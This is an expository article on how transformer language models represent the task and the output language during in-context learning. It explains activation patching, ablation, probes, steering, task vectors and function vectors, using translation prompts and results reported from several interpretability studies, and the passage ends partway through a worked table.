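# How transformers represent the task and the output language during in-context learning

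## In-context prompts, the residual stream and the tests used on it

In-context learning is a language model's ability to perform a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Atkinson and Harsha (2024), in *In-context Learning*, define it by a fall in the model's loss (its error in predicting text) as examples of a task enter the context window. They date the modern study of in-context learning to 2020 and GPT-3. Like most language models since, GPT-3 is a transformer, a network that turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector and revises that vector layer by layer. If a transformer answers correctly after a few examples, some of those vectors must depend on the task and some on the language of the answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains a network's behaviour by its internal parts, have looked for both kinds of vector.

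### One prompt, four unknowns

A typical prompt from this research, which Dumas, Wendler and colleagues used in *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024), looks like this, here with two of its five worked examples:

```
English: "computer" - Français: "ordinateur"
English: "ant" - Français: "fourmi"
English: "cloud" - Français: "
```

Each complete line is a demonstration, and "cloud" is the query. A prompt with several demonstrations is called few-shot, and one with none is called zero-shot. The final token is an opening quotation mark, after which the model predicts the first token of the answer, such as "nu" from "nuage". A concept often has several acceptable words in one language (French "commerce", "magasin" and "boutique" can all mean "shop"), so Dumas and colleagues add up the first-token probabilities of all the suitable words they find in BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary.

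Four things determine the right answer: the prompt format, in which the answer is a quoted word after the second label; the operation, which is translation rather than, say, giving the antonym; the output language, French; and the concept, CLOUD, meaning the idea apart from any language's word for it. Changing "cloud" to "lemon" changes only the concept, and replacing the quotation marks with @ changes only the format. The operation and the output language are harder to separate. Replacing the French words with Italian ones changes the output language, but one could equally describe this as switching the task from English-to-French to English-to-Italian. The prompt alone doesn't show whether a transformer stores "translate" and "French" as two items or as one.

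Demonstrations are also only one way to get a French answer. An explicit instruction ("Translate 'cloud' into French") states the operation and the language, so the model doesn't have to infer them from pairs. A model will also normally continue a French paragraph in French without being asked. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example with this kind of running text, comparing "The Colosseum is in" with "Il Colosseo è dentro" to find where a model stores the language of the prompt. In running text, the input and output languages are the same, so a vector that differs between Italian and English passages may represent the language the model has just processed rather than the one it is about to produce. The word-pair prompt separates the two, since the query is in English and the answer is in French. However, the label "Français:" appears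 right before every answer and names the language much as an instruction would. Because of these differences, a finding from one kind of prompt needs to be tested again before it is extended to another.

### The residual stream

The vector at each token position is that token's residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, which the model looks up in a table, and every layer then updates it. In the notation of Dumas and colleagues, the update at token position i and layer j is

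```
h_i^(j) = h_i^(j-1) + f_j( h_1^(j-1), ..., h_i^(j-1) )
```

The plus sign in the formula means that each layer adds a term to the token's existing vector instead of replacing it. A token's residual stream is therefore its embedding plus everything the layers have added since, which is how *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it. The function f_j takes the previous layer's states at positions 1 to i, so a layer can use information from the token itself and earlier tokens, but not from later ones. After the last layer, a learned linear map and a softmax (which turns scores into probabilities) convert the final token's vector into a prediction of the next token.

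Inside f_j there are two parts. As Zhang, Zhang and colleagues set out in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of the field, the attention heads add their outputs first, and the MLP then works on the result:

```
x_mid  = x + Attention(x)
x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)
```

An attention head gives each earlier token a weight, extracts information from those tokens' vectors with a linear map, and adds the weighted combination to the current token's vector. Elhage and colleagues stress that which tokens a head attends to is separate from what it copies from them, with a different pair of matrices determining each. The MLP applies a non-linear transformation to each token's vector separately, so it moves nothing between tokens. Zhang and colleagues compare this transformation to a memory, in which the first matrix detects a pattern in the vector and the second adds the content associated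 with that pattern.

The final token of the prompt above is a quotation mark, whose embedding contains no information about clouds or French. Only attention heads can bring that information to the final position, where the MLPs can then combine or convert it.

One vector can hold several such items at once. The residual stream of a large model can have tens of thousands of dimensions, while a single head often works in 64 or 128, so different heads can write into directions that barely interfere. *Talking Heads* analyzed two trained language models and found features in small subspaces of this kind, which some layers wrote and later layers read. The architecture allows the final token's vector to hold both a language and a concept in the same way, but only experiments can show whether a given model does this.

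### What the five tests can show

Researchers have two common ways of reading a residual stream and three of changing it. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make the distinction between reading and changing their main dividing line. Observation establishes that a state and a behaviour occur together, while intervention establishes that changing the state changes the behaviour, on average, over the prompts tested. They annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than their methods supported, often because of verbs such as "encodes". They allow that some of this may be loose convention rather than error.

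A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a label from a model's internal states, such as the output language from the final token's vector at some layer. High accuracy shows that the label can be recovered from the state, but not that the model uses it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives the analogy of block letters thrown into a pond. A sufficiently good instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond does nothing with the word. A probe can also pick up an accidental correlate of the label. One that separates French-output prompts from Italian-output prompts may be detecting only a trace of the text "Français:" in the prompt, rather than anything more abstract.

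The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's own output matrix to an intermediate state, skipping the remaining layers, and lists the tokens that score highest. Zhang and colleagues point out that this assumes intermediate states use the same coordinates as the last layer. The assumption often holds for the residual stream, holds less reliably for the outputs of components within a layer, and can fail in models whose representations rotate with depth. An uninformative reading is therefore weak evidence that the state lacks the information. For example, a state could carry "answer in French" in a form that doesn't raise the score of any particular French word until a later layer combines it with a concept. Later layers also may not use a word that does appear under the lens.

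Activation patching replaces a state in one run with a state from another. *PatchLens* (2026) describes it as three runs. The source prompt (S), "The Eiffel Tower is in", gives "Paris", and the target prompt (T), "The Colosseum is in", gives "Rome". The third run repeats the target prompt with the state at one layer and position copied from the source run. The experimenter sets h_i^(j)(T) = h_i'^(j)(S) and lets the run continue. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that state was sufficient to carry the difference.

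Patching can only find what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the pair "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them locates components that deal with the person, but misses any that represent the fact that the answer should be a country. Similarly, patching between an English-to-French and an English-to-Italian prompt can locate the language but not the operation, which both prompts share. A patch that changes nothing is also hard to interpret, because the patched component may still be part of the mechanism. Suppose two components, A and B, feed a third, and the behaviour needs both. Copying a working A into a run where B is still wrong will not restore the behaviour, even though the behaviour depends on A. A patch that has no effect therefore does not justify the conclusion *PatchLens* draws from it, that the information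 lay elsewhere.

Heimersheim and Nanda argue that the direction of a patch matters. Denoising copies a state from a run that shows the behaviour into one that lacks it, which tests whether the state is sufficient for the behaviour. Noising copies in the opposite direction and tests whether the state is necessary. If the behaviour needs both components A and B, noising them one at a time identifies both, while denoising them one at a time identifies neither. If either component is enough, these results are reversed.

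Ablation tests whether part of a model is necessary by removing it. The experimenter sets a component's output to zero, or to its average over many prompts, or deletes one direction from the residual stream, and looks at what fails. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled than zero, because zero has no special meaning inside a network. In most situations they prefer patching to either, because an ablation does damage if the component matters for anything the model represents about the prompt. In their Colosseum prompt, that includes the facts that the sentence is English, that it concerns a particular landmark, and that it states a fact about a location. Ablation can also understate a component's role, since other heads sometimes take over when one is missing. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that such backups restore about 70% of the lost effect on the output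 scores.

A test of sufficiency may therefore give no information about necessity, and vice versa. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves this for a simplified model with a single block. In that model, the effect of patching a component depends on how much its activation differs between the two prompts, while the effect of ablating it depends on how large its activation is in the receiving prompt, and neither quantity bounds the other. If five heads each carry enough of the contrast between French and Italian to flip the answer, patching any one of them flips it, but removing any one may have no effect. Joshi and colleagues apply a stricter standard, under which calling a component "necessary" is a claim about what a particular run would have produced without it. An average over prompts does not establish that, but they still recommend testing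 in both directions as a practical step.

Steering adds a vector to the residual stream, scaled by a number that sets its strength. The vector is often the average state over prompts that show a behaviour minus the average over prompts that do not. Successful steering gives the experimenter what Joshi and colleagues call a control handle, but it does not show that the model has a variable for the thing steered. The vector may mix several concepts, other vectors may work just as well, and it may affect the output by a route that the model does not normally use. For example, a vector that raised the score of every French word would produce French, whether or not the model normally switches language that way. Two constructions common in work on in-context learning build on these interventions. A task vector is one token's state from a few-shot prompt, patched into another prompt. A function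 vector is a sum of average attention-head outputs, added to the stream.

No single test is enough to establish where a transformer represents a task. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls for three results together: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, and the effect holds on prompts that were not used to find it. The book also warns that a patched-in state may not fit the context that receives it.

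### Patching a toy model

An invented model with four layers illustrates patching by layer. The target prompt has English-to-French demonstrations and the query "cloud", so its normal answer is "nuage". The source prompt has the same format but has English-to-Italian demonstrations and the query "book", so its normal answer is "libro". At the final token, layer 1 adds only a marker that an answer comes next. Layer 2 adds the output language, which its heads copy from the demonstrations. Layer 3 adds the concept, which its heads copy from the query, and layer 4 turns the language and concept into a word. The experimenter copies the final token's state from the source run into the target run after one chosen layer, and the remaining layers run as usual.

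| Patch after | The copied state contains | Later layers add, from the target prompt | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | answer marker | French, CLOUD | "nuage" |
| Layer 2 | answer marker, Italian | CLOUD | "nuvola" |
| Layer 3 | answer marker, Italian, BOOK | neither language nor concept | "libro" |

In the middle row, the output is "nuvola", Italian for "cloud", which is the right answer to neither prompt. In the update rule, f_3 takes the states of all positions after layer 2 as input, and the patch replaced only the last of these, so the vectors at the earlier tokens still belong to the target prompt. The heads of layer 3 therefore still read "cloud" at the query's position and add CLOUD to a state that already contains Italian. If the model had written the concept before the language, the same patch would have given "livre", French for "book". No mixed answer would have appeared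 if one layer had written both.

The unchanged output in the top row shows only that later layers can resupply anything the final token holds about language after layer 1. The model may well represent French elsewhere by then, because the states of the French words in the demonstrations may already be distinctively French. In real models, several layers may write the language to the final token. Later heads would then read from the French demonstrations again and partly undo a patch made after the first of these layers.

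Dumas and colleagues ran this experiment on Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, and got the three outcomes in the same order, but with gradual rather than sharp transitions. They plot probabilities, so a steep rise at one layer can reflect a modest change in a token's score before the softmax. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to this score can raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

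The toy example assumed that both prompts share a format, and Dumas and colleagues tested how much this matters. Their target prompt asked for a translation from French into Chinese. Some source prompts used the usual template but with random words in random languages, so there was no task to infer. Patching the final token from these prompts did not hurt performance at layers 0 to 11. When the source prompt contained only a label and a quotation mark, accuracy fell from layer 4 onwards. With @ in place of the quotation marks, patching hurt performance at the earliest layers but had little effect at layers 5 to 11. Shuffling the characters of the source prompt made the correct answer very unlikely.

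They interpret the results to mean that the final token first holds a general marker, roughly "the answer goes here", and holds nothing specific to the translation until about layer 11. The results fit the first claim well, but the second is less certain because the experiment uses noising, which cannot detect information that later layers would restore anyway. Some information about the task could therefore be present but redundant before layer 11.

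### Three meanings of "overwritten"

Writers on this subject often remark that one piece of information overwrites another, and the word covers three different events.

In one sense of "overwrite", the experimenter replaces a state. Dumas and colleagues use the word this way when they suggest that a patch at layer 12 overwrites the target prompt's output language with the source prompt's. The experimenter removed the old vector from that position, so its absence is not evidence of what the model does without intervention.

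A model can itself cancel or outweigh a vector already in its residual stream. Layers can only add to the stream, so a layer removes a vector by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues hold that information persists in the stream unless a layer deletes it this way. They report "hints" of such deletion in MLP neurons whose output weights point nearly opposite to their input weights, and in attention heads that attend mostly to the current token and write back roughly the negative of what they read. They add that these components may delete information only under certain conditions. When a vector is outweighed instead, it stays in the sum, but a larger vector that favours a different answer determines the output.

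In the remaining event, the information in a state doesn't change, but every component that would use it has already read it. For example, Dumas and colleagues patched the token of the word to be translated at a given layer and all later ones. When they started anywhere from layer 0 to layer 15, the model translated the source prompt's concept into the target prompt's language. When they started later, the patch lost its effect. By then, on their account, the final token had stopped attending to that word. The word's state could still encode the concept as clearly as before.

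In both cancellation and this last case, a late edit to the original information has no effect on the answer, so this test does not distinguish them. A linear probe can help. If it still recovers the information from the later state, the model has not cancelled it, although something larger may have outweighed it.

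## Task vectors: one token's state in place of the demonstrations

Dumas and colleagues patched a state from one few-shot prompt into another that had its own demonstrations. Those demonstrations already fixed the format and the operation, so the experiment couldn't show how much of the task the copied state held. Hendel, Geva and Globerson removed the demonstrations from the receiving prompt in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023). If a single token's state can make a model translate a word given without demonstrations, that state must supply everything about the task that the word itself doesn't.

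### Learning a task and applying it

Hendel and colleagues divide in-context learning into two steps. The model first compresses the demonstrations S into a vector θ, and then computes the answer to the query x from x and θ, without going back to S:

```
θ = A(S)             (learning)
answer = f(x; θ)     (application)
```

A and f are stages of one forward pass, with A in the earlier layers and f in the later ones. To test the idea, the experimenter needs a θ that has nothing to do with x, since a state taken after the real query might already contain the answer. Hendel and colleagues therefore end the source prompt with a dummy query. For translation, the two prompts could look like this:

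```
source:  dog → chien, house → maison, tree →
target:  cloud →
```

The experimenter patches the state of the source prompt's last arrow onto the target prompt's arrow at the same layer. If the model outputs "nuage", the patch transferred the task and not the answer to the dummy query, which would be "arbre". The experimenter tries several layers on development queries and keeps the most accurate, usually one near the middle of the model.

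Hendel and colleagues tried this on models from the LLaMA, GPT-J and Pythia families, with tasks that included translation, grammatical changes, factual recall and operations on letters and lists. Patched prompts kept roughly 80 to 90% of the accuracy that the models reached with demonstrations, compared with 10 to 20% for the query alone.

They also patched task vectors into prompts that demonstrated a different task. For example, when they patched the gerund vector into a prompt with past-tense demonstrations, the model mostly produced gerunds, even though its later layers could still have attended to the past-tense pairs. The later layers therefore probably rely mainly on the state at the arrow in a normal run too.

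An English-to-French vector that works on a bare English word must contain the format, the operation and the output language. The experiment doesn't show whether these are separate parts of the vector. Tentative evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a model's state as a sum of a few features. Researchers label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most. In the small model Gemma 2B, most task vectors reduce to 5 to 15 features. For translation out of English, one of these appears to mean "translate from English into a foreign language", and others activate on foreign text and may specify which language. That would put the operation and the language in different features. However, the method optimizes the features to make the model perform the task, so it may select features that the model doesn't normally use.

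### Which tokens hold a usable state

Hendel and colleagues extracted their vectors only from the token before the answer. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, also examined the other format tokens and tracked the vector as the number of examples grew. They used Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and repeated the main experiments on Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion. Their 14 simple tasks included antonyms, capitals, English-to-French translation, picking a word from a list, and counting. Each example labeled the input "Q:" and the answer "A:", so no label named a language. They chose a layer for each task using 50 development queries and 8-shot prompts, and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the listed one exactly. Exact matching marks some good translations and antonyms as wrong,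 but it does so in every condition.

They extracted vectors from the colon before the answer in prompts with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 examples. On 12 of the 14 tasks, vectors taken after more examples gave higher accuracy on zero-shot prompts. The ratio of this accuracy to ordinary few-shot accuracy stayed fairly stable as examples were added. One token's state can therefore accumulate evidence from many demonstrations. In Gemma 3, the vectors for a task also tended to become shorter and more alike with more examples. In some Qwen3 models they became longer and more varied, so the process doesn't require convergence.

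The other format tokens are the "Q", the colon after it, the line break and the "A". Li and colleagues searched for the best layer for each token separately, then patched the token's state at that layer onto the same token in a zero-shot prompt. Accuracy was close to zero in most tasks. They attribute the few exceptions mainly to tasks where the answer sometimes begins with the same token as the input.

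By contrast, once a prompt contained one complete example, a linear probe on almost any format token could identify which of the 14 tasks the prompt demonstrated, with nearly perfect accuracy. Some of this accuracy could come from vocabulary, since a prompt full of country names is easy to recognize. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the test on nine list tasks with a shared vocabulary, and accuracy remained high. Some of these tasks still differ in the length of the list or the answer, but the three that choose the first, middle or last of five words do not, so the probe must pick up something about the rule. Probes alone might have suggested that the model holds a task vector at every token.

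The colon before the answer and the other format tokens hold some task information in a similar form. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, Li and colleagues trained classifiers on the other format tokens and applied them to the colon before the answer. The classifiers identified the tasks perfectly, except for those involving list operations, where they scored about 75 to 80%. Patching states from the colon after "Q" onto the colon before the answer also partly induced some tasks. When a patch fails at the original token, the state there may therefore still contain usable task information that later components don't read from that position.

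### From the demonstrations' answers to the final token

These patches covered only the format tokens, not the answers. In *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied the answers, using prompts such as "China is Beijing. Japan is Tokyo. Germany is". They call the state at the final "is" the global task vector and the state at each demonstration's answer, such as "Beijing", a local task vector.

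To test the global vector, they patched it into a zero-shot prompt, as Hendel and colleagues had done. To test the local vectors, they used a second few-shot prompt with different demonstrations and random answers. They replaced the states at its answer tokens with those from a prompt with correct answers and left the state at the final "is" unchanged. In LLaMA 7B, on the capitals task, the local patch worked best at layers 6 to 10 and the global patch at layers 12 to 15. This fits a sequence in which information from each demonstration first collects at its answer token, and attention heads at the final token then gather it.

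Saliency maps are consistent with this sequence. Each value in a map is an attention weight multiplied by the effect that a small change in that weight would have on the model's error. Zheng and colleagues found the highest values on the connections from the demonstrations' answers to the final "is". *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern at layer 12 of a language model in which patching worked best at layer 13. When Zheng and colleagues set the answers' states to zero on the capitals task, performance did not drop until they had zeroed all of them, so any one answer seems to be enough to identify the task.

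### When the model can stop reading the demonstrations

A successful patch doesn't show that the model normally stops using the demonstrations once the final token holds the task. Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024) tested whether it does by setting all attention to the demonstrations to zero from a chosen layer upwards. They had four models translate whole sentences between English and French, with five demonstrations in the prompt and the neutral markers "Q:" and "A:". From the chosen layer on, the model had to rely on what earlier layers had written into the states of the source sentence and the tokens after it.

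When the cut came in the early layers, the translations scored close to zero on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. In the middle layers, moving the cut up by one layer could raise the score by more than 20 points. The score levelled off near its normal value at around layer 25 of 32 in GPT-Neo 2.7B and layers 15 to 20 of 30 in BLOOM 3B. For Llama 7B and its chat version, which have 32 layers, Sia and colleagues give layers 13 to 15 in their overview. In a closer comparison of the two models, they give about layer 18 for translation into French and layer 14 for translation into English. They expected the score to level off earlier for English because English dominates the training data.

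Sia and colleagues also cut attention to the source sentence, to check whether the model had finished reading it by the plateau, which would mean that the plateau had little to do with the task. Scores then recovered only at much higher layers, and in GPT-Neo and Llama they never came close to normal. The models therefore still need the source sentence after they can do without the demonstrations. Dumas and colleagues found a similar order for single words, with the output language in place before the concept. The comparison is loose because a model translating a sentence has to return to the source for each new word.

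In another experiment, they disabled attention in one layer at a time. Disabling it in layer 15, 16, 17 or 18 made Llama 7B noticeably worse at translating into French. The steep rise had occurred at about the same layers. Disabling attention in any one layer from layer 20 onwards made little difference.

These results support the idea that the model first learns the task and then applies it, but not the idea that everything passes through one token. The cut would have had the same effect if the model had spread the task over all the words of the source sentence by the middle layers. Sia and colleagues also mention that Llama 7B could translate without examples or instructions when given the labels "English:" and "French:". The prompts of Dumas and colleagues contained similar labels, so their demonstrations may have contributed less than the neutral ones used here.

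### Tasks that one vector does not carry

The two exceptions among Li and colleagues' 14 tasks were counting how many of three words name a colour and counting how many name a fruit. All three Gemma models became much better at these tasks with more examples in the prompt, but vectors taken after 32 examples recovered less than half of the accuracy that the examples gave. Li and colleagues suggest that counting depends on intermediate results that the model doesn't condense into one state, or on a process that a patched state can't restart. A patch also erases what earlier layers wrote at that token, but that can't be the whole explanation, because function vectors, which are added to the state instead of replacing it, also did poorly on such tasks.

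By the same criterion, English-to-French translation fails in all three Qwen3 models, as do the counting tasks and choosing the first of five words. Translation is one of the standard demonstrations of task vectors, so its failure here seriously limits how far the result generalizes between model families. Qwen3 may still represent the translation task, but spread over several tokens or layers.

Zheng and colleagues found that rules invented by the experimenter are also difficult cases, such as labelling a string 1 if it has more than five characters and 0 otherwise. No single example reveals the threshold, so the model has to combine several. LLaMA 7B reached an accuracy of 0.79 with eight demonstrations. With the global vector, it reached 0.49 when the vector came from one prompt and 0.63 when it was averaged over many. With the local vectors, it reached 0.66 from one prompt and 0.58 with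 averaging. On capitals, the averaged global vector gave 0.92, compared with 0.86 for the demonstrations. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a global vector forms for tasks the model knows from training, and that invented rules stay distributed over the local vectors.

The patching evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks. The local vectors go into a prompt full of random zeros and ones, which shows the model the answer format, whereas the global vector goes into a bare query. When the global vector failed, the model often produced a token other than 0 or 1, so part of the local vectors' advantage may come from the format of the receiving prompt. The advantage also varies between models. In Vicuna 7B, the averaged global vector scored 0.78 on a digit-threshold task, while the local vectors scored at most 0.66.

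One of their controls also fits badly with their explanation. They propose that local vectors come to resemble each other in knowledge tasks, so averaging them loses little, while in categorization tasks each vector holds a different piece of evidence. But when they averaged the local vectors within a prompt and put the average at every answer position, LLaMA 7B's accuracy fell to zero on all five knowledge tasks and stayed at 0.66 on the string-length task. Their ablation results are better evidence for a difference between the two kinds of task. Erasing the answers' states one after another lowered accuracy gradually on the invented rule, but on the capitals task accuracy didn't fall until the last state was erased.

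Global and local vectors have so far performed about equally well on translation. In a test of Llama 3 8B on 100 items, including short phrases such as "Black cat", the global vector scored 0.79 and the local vectors 0.81.

A single vector can also stop working partway through an answer. Li and colleagues built prompts that chain several tasks, so that "liberal, continue" becomes "libéral, stop", a French translation followed by an English antonym. The vector from the colon before the answer induced the first task, but its effect did not last to the second. It worked better in some tasks that repeat one operation or rearrange a list, where the same rule covers every part of the answer.

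The state for the next task forms at the comma just before that task's answer. Li and colleagues took the comma's state from an 8-shot prompt and patched it onto the comma in a zero-shot run. The next word was correct in 30 to 46% of cases in the Gemma models and 20 to 29% in the Qwen3 models. When they patched the colon's state onto the comma instead, accuracy was at most 0.4%. The comma patches still did worse than vectors for single tasks, and they suspect that the full representation of a later task is split between the colon and the commas. In the "libéral, stop" example, the output language and the operation both change at the comma. A model can evidently prepare both shortly before using them, instead of storing one language for the whole answer.

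### A task vector as one blended demonstration

Dong and colleagues offer a theory of what a task vector is and which tasks it should fail on. They conjecture that the vector acts like a single demonstration, formed as a weighted sum of the original ones. For a prompt with ten English-French pairs, the vector at the final arrow would represent one blended pair, with a mix of the ten English words as its input and a mix of the ten French words as its output.

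The argument starts from a simplified transformer with linear attention, which omits the softmax. Its task is to infer an unknown matrix W from pairs of vectors (x_i, y_i) with y_i = W x_i, and then to apply W to a new x. Earlier theoretical work had shown that the best single layer of this kind estimates W by summing over the demonstrations:

```
W_est ∝ y_1 x_1ᵀ + y_2 x_2ᵀ + ... + y_n x_nᵀ
```

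Each term is a rank-one matrix, which means that its output always lies along a single direction, whatever the input. A sum of n such terms can have a rank of up to n and can represent a correspondingly richer mapping. Dong and colleagues then put an empty token between x_i and y_i to stand for the arrow. They show that training can settle into a state where the first layer writes weighted sums of the demonstrations at the arrows. With weights β_i, and leaving out constant factors, a task vector consists of

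```
x_tv = β_1 x_1 + ... + β_n x_n
y_tv = β_1 y_1 + ... + β_n y_n
```

When the experimenter patches this vector into a zero-shot prompt, the model has one pair to learn from, and its estimate becomes

```
W_est ∝ y_tv x_tvᵀ
```

This matrix has rank one, no matter how many demonstrations went into the blend. The vector therefore can't support a task that needs a matrix of higher rank, although the original prompt could have.

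To test the prediction, Dong and colleagues chose tasks that no rank-one matrix can perform, in which the mapping runs in both directions within the same prompt. For example, if a prompt mixes "hello → bonjour" with "chien → dog", the model must translate English into French and French into English. In the linear model, W must then turn x into y and y into x. All outputs of a rank-one matrix lie along one direction, so x and y must both lie along it, and y = cx for some number c. Applying W twice multiplies x by c² and must give back x, so c is 1 or -1. The only possible mappings are therefore y = x, which copies the input, and y = -x, which negates it.

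They then ran such tasks on Llama 7B with ten demonstrations:

| Task | One direction: demonstrations / vector | Reverse direction: demonstrations / vector | Mixed directions: demonstrations / vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and French | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.82 / 0.70 | 0.54 / 0.35 |
| English and Italian | 0.84 / 0.78 | 0.82 / 0.74 | 0.70 / 0.47 |
| English and Spanish | 0.92 / 0.88 | 0.89 / 0.75 | 0.64 / 0.43 |
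| Lower and upper case | 1.00 / 0.91 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.55 |

The vector did almost as well as the demonstrations or somewhat worse on tasks with a single direction, but much worse on tasks with mixed directions. The case-switching task gives the clearest evidence, because the demonstrations worked perfectly there, whereas on mixed English and French the model had trouble even with all ten examples. With the vector, Llama usually produced the right letter but did not reliably produce it in the required case. Copying scored 0.98 with the vector and 1.00 with demonstrations, while antonyms scored 0.73 and 0.83. Dong and colleagues regard copying and antonyms as the two exceptions that the proof allows, treating an antonym as the equivalent of -x.

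The derivation can't apply literally to Llama. A rank-one matrix would also fail at translating in one direction, since "chien" and "maison" are not multiples of a single vector, yet the English-to-French vector scored 0.84. The model must do most of the translating with what it learned in training, and the vector only has to indicate which learned mapping to use. The looser claim is that a task vector helps about as much as one demonstration. This roughly holds for mixed-direction tasks, where Llama 13B scored 51% with a vector and no demonstrations, and 45% with one demonstration and no vector. But for translation it scored 74% with the vector and only 58% with one demonstration. A vector that blends ten examples seems to identify the task better than a single example does, while still losing the rule about direction.

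Another possible explanation for the failure on mixed directions involves the output language more directly. In such a prompt the output language depends on the query, and the final arrow comes after the query, so by the middle layers the arrow's state may already specify the language that the dummy query requires. A vector taken after "chien" would then encode "answer in English", which is right for a French query and wrong for an English one. With queries drawn equally from both languages, this would also cut accuracy roughly in half. Sorting the errors by the language of the dummy query would distinguish this explanation from the blended demonstration.

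If one blended example contains too little information, several should help. Dong and colleagues tested this by patching a different task vector into every arrow of a few-shot prompt and comparing the result with patching only the last arrow. In Llama 13B, accuracy on mixed-direction tasks rose by 1 to 2 percentage points, depending on the number of demonstrations, and accuracy on ordinary translation hardly changed. The gains are consistent with the conjecture but add little support to it, because they are about the size of the variation between repeated trials.

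### Task vectors in models trained from scratch

Language models form task vectors without being designed to, and their training data are too varied to show why. In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on synthetic tasks to look for the conditions under which task vectors form. In the main task, each prompt lists pairs of an input x and an output w·x, where w is a hidden list of six numbers that changes from prompt to prompt, so inferring the task means inferring w. They copied the state at an example's output onto a placeholder token in front of a single new query. No query precedes the extracted state, so it can't contain information about one.

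With this vector, a three-layer model had a mean squared error of about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for random guessing. The vector therefore contained much of the information about w, though the model did somewhat better with the examples themselves. The vector worked best when taken from the second layer. It was less useful in deeper models, and nearly useless in eight-layer models with ordinary training, even though those models could still learn from examples. Yang and colleagues infer that deeper models spread the task over several layers. In some configurations, the vector was clearest after about four examples and then became less distinct, whereas in the pretrained Gemma models vectors kept improving up to 32 examples.

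Adding a term to the training loss made the vector reliable. The term penalized the model whenever it failed to answer a query without examples, using its own extracted state. Eight-layer models trained this way did about as well from the vector as from the examples, provided that the chosen layer was in the middle or later. They also handled prompts unlike those in training, such as ones where the task changed partway through, at least as well as models trained without the term. A task vector can therefore be useful to a model, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee that one will form.

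The prompt format mattered a great deal. Yang and colleagues found no task vector when they put a separator between input and output, as Hendel and colleagues had done. Dong and colleagues did derive task vectors for this format in their linear transformers, and the vectors performed about as well as one demonstration. Their linear transformers received explicit position information and let the demonstrations attend to each other in both directions, while the models of Yang and colleagues had neither feature. Dong and colleagues also concede that states at the arrows don't reduce the model's error on the task itself. In their analysis, these states are useful as backup copies when training randomly deletes tokens. Yang and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that an arrow already has a meaning for pretrained language models, which makes it a natural place to summarize the task.

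A model can also learn from its context without representing the task as a whole. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, in which the next state is random and depends only on the current one. When the training data came from few chains, the network memorized them. Its first attention layer linked each state to the one before it, its second pooled this information over the whole sequence into a representation of the chain, and later components used that representation to predict the next state. When the training data came from many chains, the network instead used an induction head, which finds earlier occurrences of the current state in the sequence and predicts from what followed them, without needing a summary of the task.

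The memorizing network resembles a language model translating English to French, since both have the mapping in their weights and only need to identify it. That may be why a single vector often works for capitals and translations but does worse for rules invented in the prompt. Whether the mapping is already in the weights can't be the only factor, though, because Llama 7B can convert letters in both directions, yet its task vector failed when a prompt mixed the two.

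## Function vectors: the task as a sum of attention-head outputs

A task vector also contains whatever else is in that token's residual stream. The task can reach the final token only through attention heads, so a narrower search would look for the heads that carry it there. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) did this search, independently of Hendel and colleagues.

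*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* first tested a cruder method. It averaged the final token's whole hidden state over many antonym prompts, then added the average to the final token's state in a zero-shot prompt. At layer 12 of GPT-J's 28 layers, this produced the right antonym 24.3% of the time. The average state evidently contained some information about the task, so the next step was to find a vector with less unrelated information.

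### Choosing the heads

Their procedure has seven steps:

1. For each task t, collect 100 clean prompts, each with ten correct demonstrations and a query that the model answers correctly.
2. Record what every attention head writes at the final token, and average each head's output over the clean prompts.
3. Make 25 corrupted prompts per task by shuffling the answers among the demonstrations, so that inputs and answers no longer correspond.
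4. Run the model on a corrupted prompt, replace one head's output at the final token with its clean average, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer y rises.
5. Average this rise over all corrupted prompts and all tasks, and keep the heads with the highest averages.
6. For task t, add up the clean average outputs of these heads. The sum is the function vector v_t.
7. Add v_t to the final token's residual stream after a chosen layer of a new prompt.

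The rise in step 4 is the head's causal indirect effect, or CIE:

```
CIE(head) = P(y | corrupted prompt, head patched) - P(y | corrupted prompt)
```

Step 5 pools the tasks, so each model has one set of selected heads for all tasks. The function vectors for two tasks differ only because these heads' average outputs differ between the tasks.

Suppose an invented model has three heads and a residual stream with three dimensions, and gives "nuage" a probability of 0.10 on this corrupted prompt:

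```
dog → maison, house → arbre, tree → chien, cloud →
```

The table shows the effect of patching in each head's clean average. The antonym column comes from the same procedure with antonym prompts.

| Head | P("nuage") after patching | CIE, translation | CIE, antonyms | Average CIE | Average output on translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 | (2, 0, 1) |
| B | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 | (0, 3, -1) |
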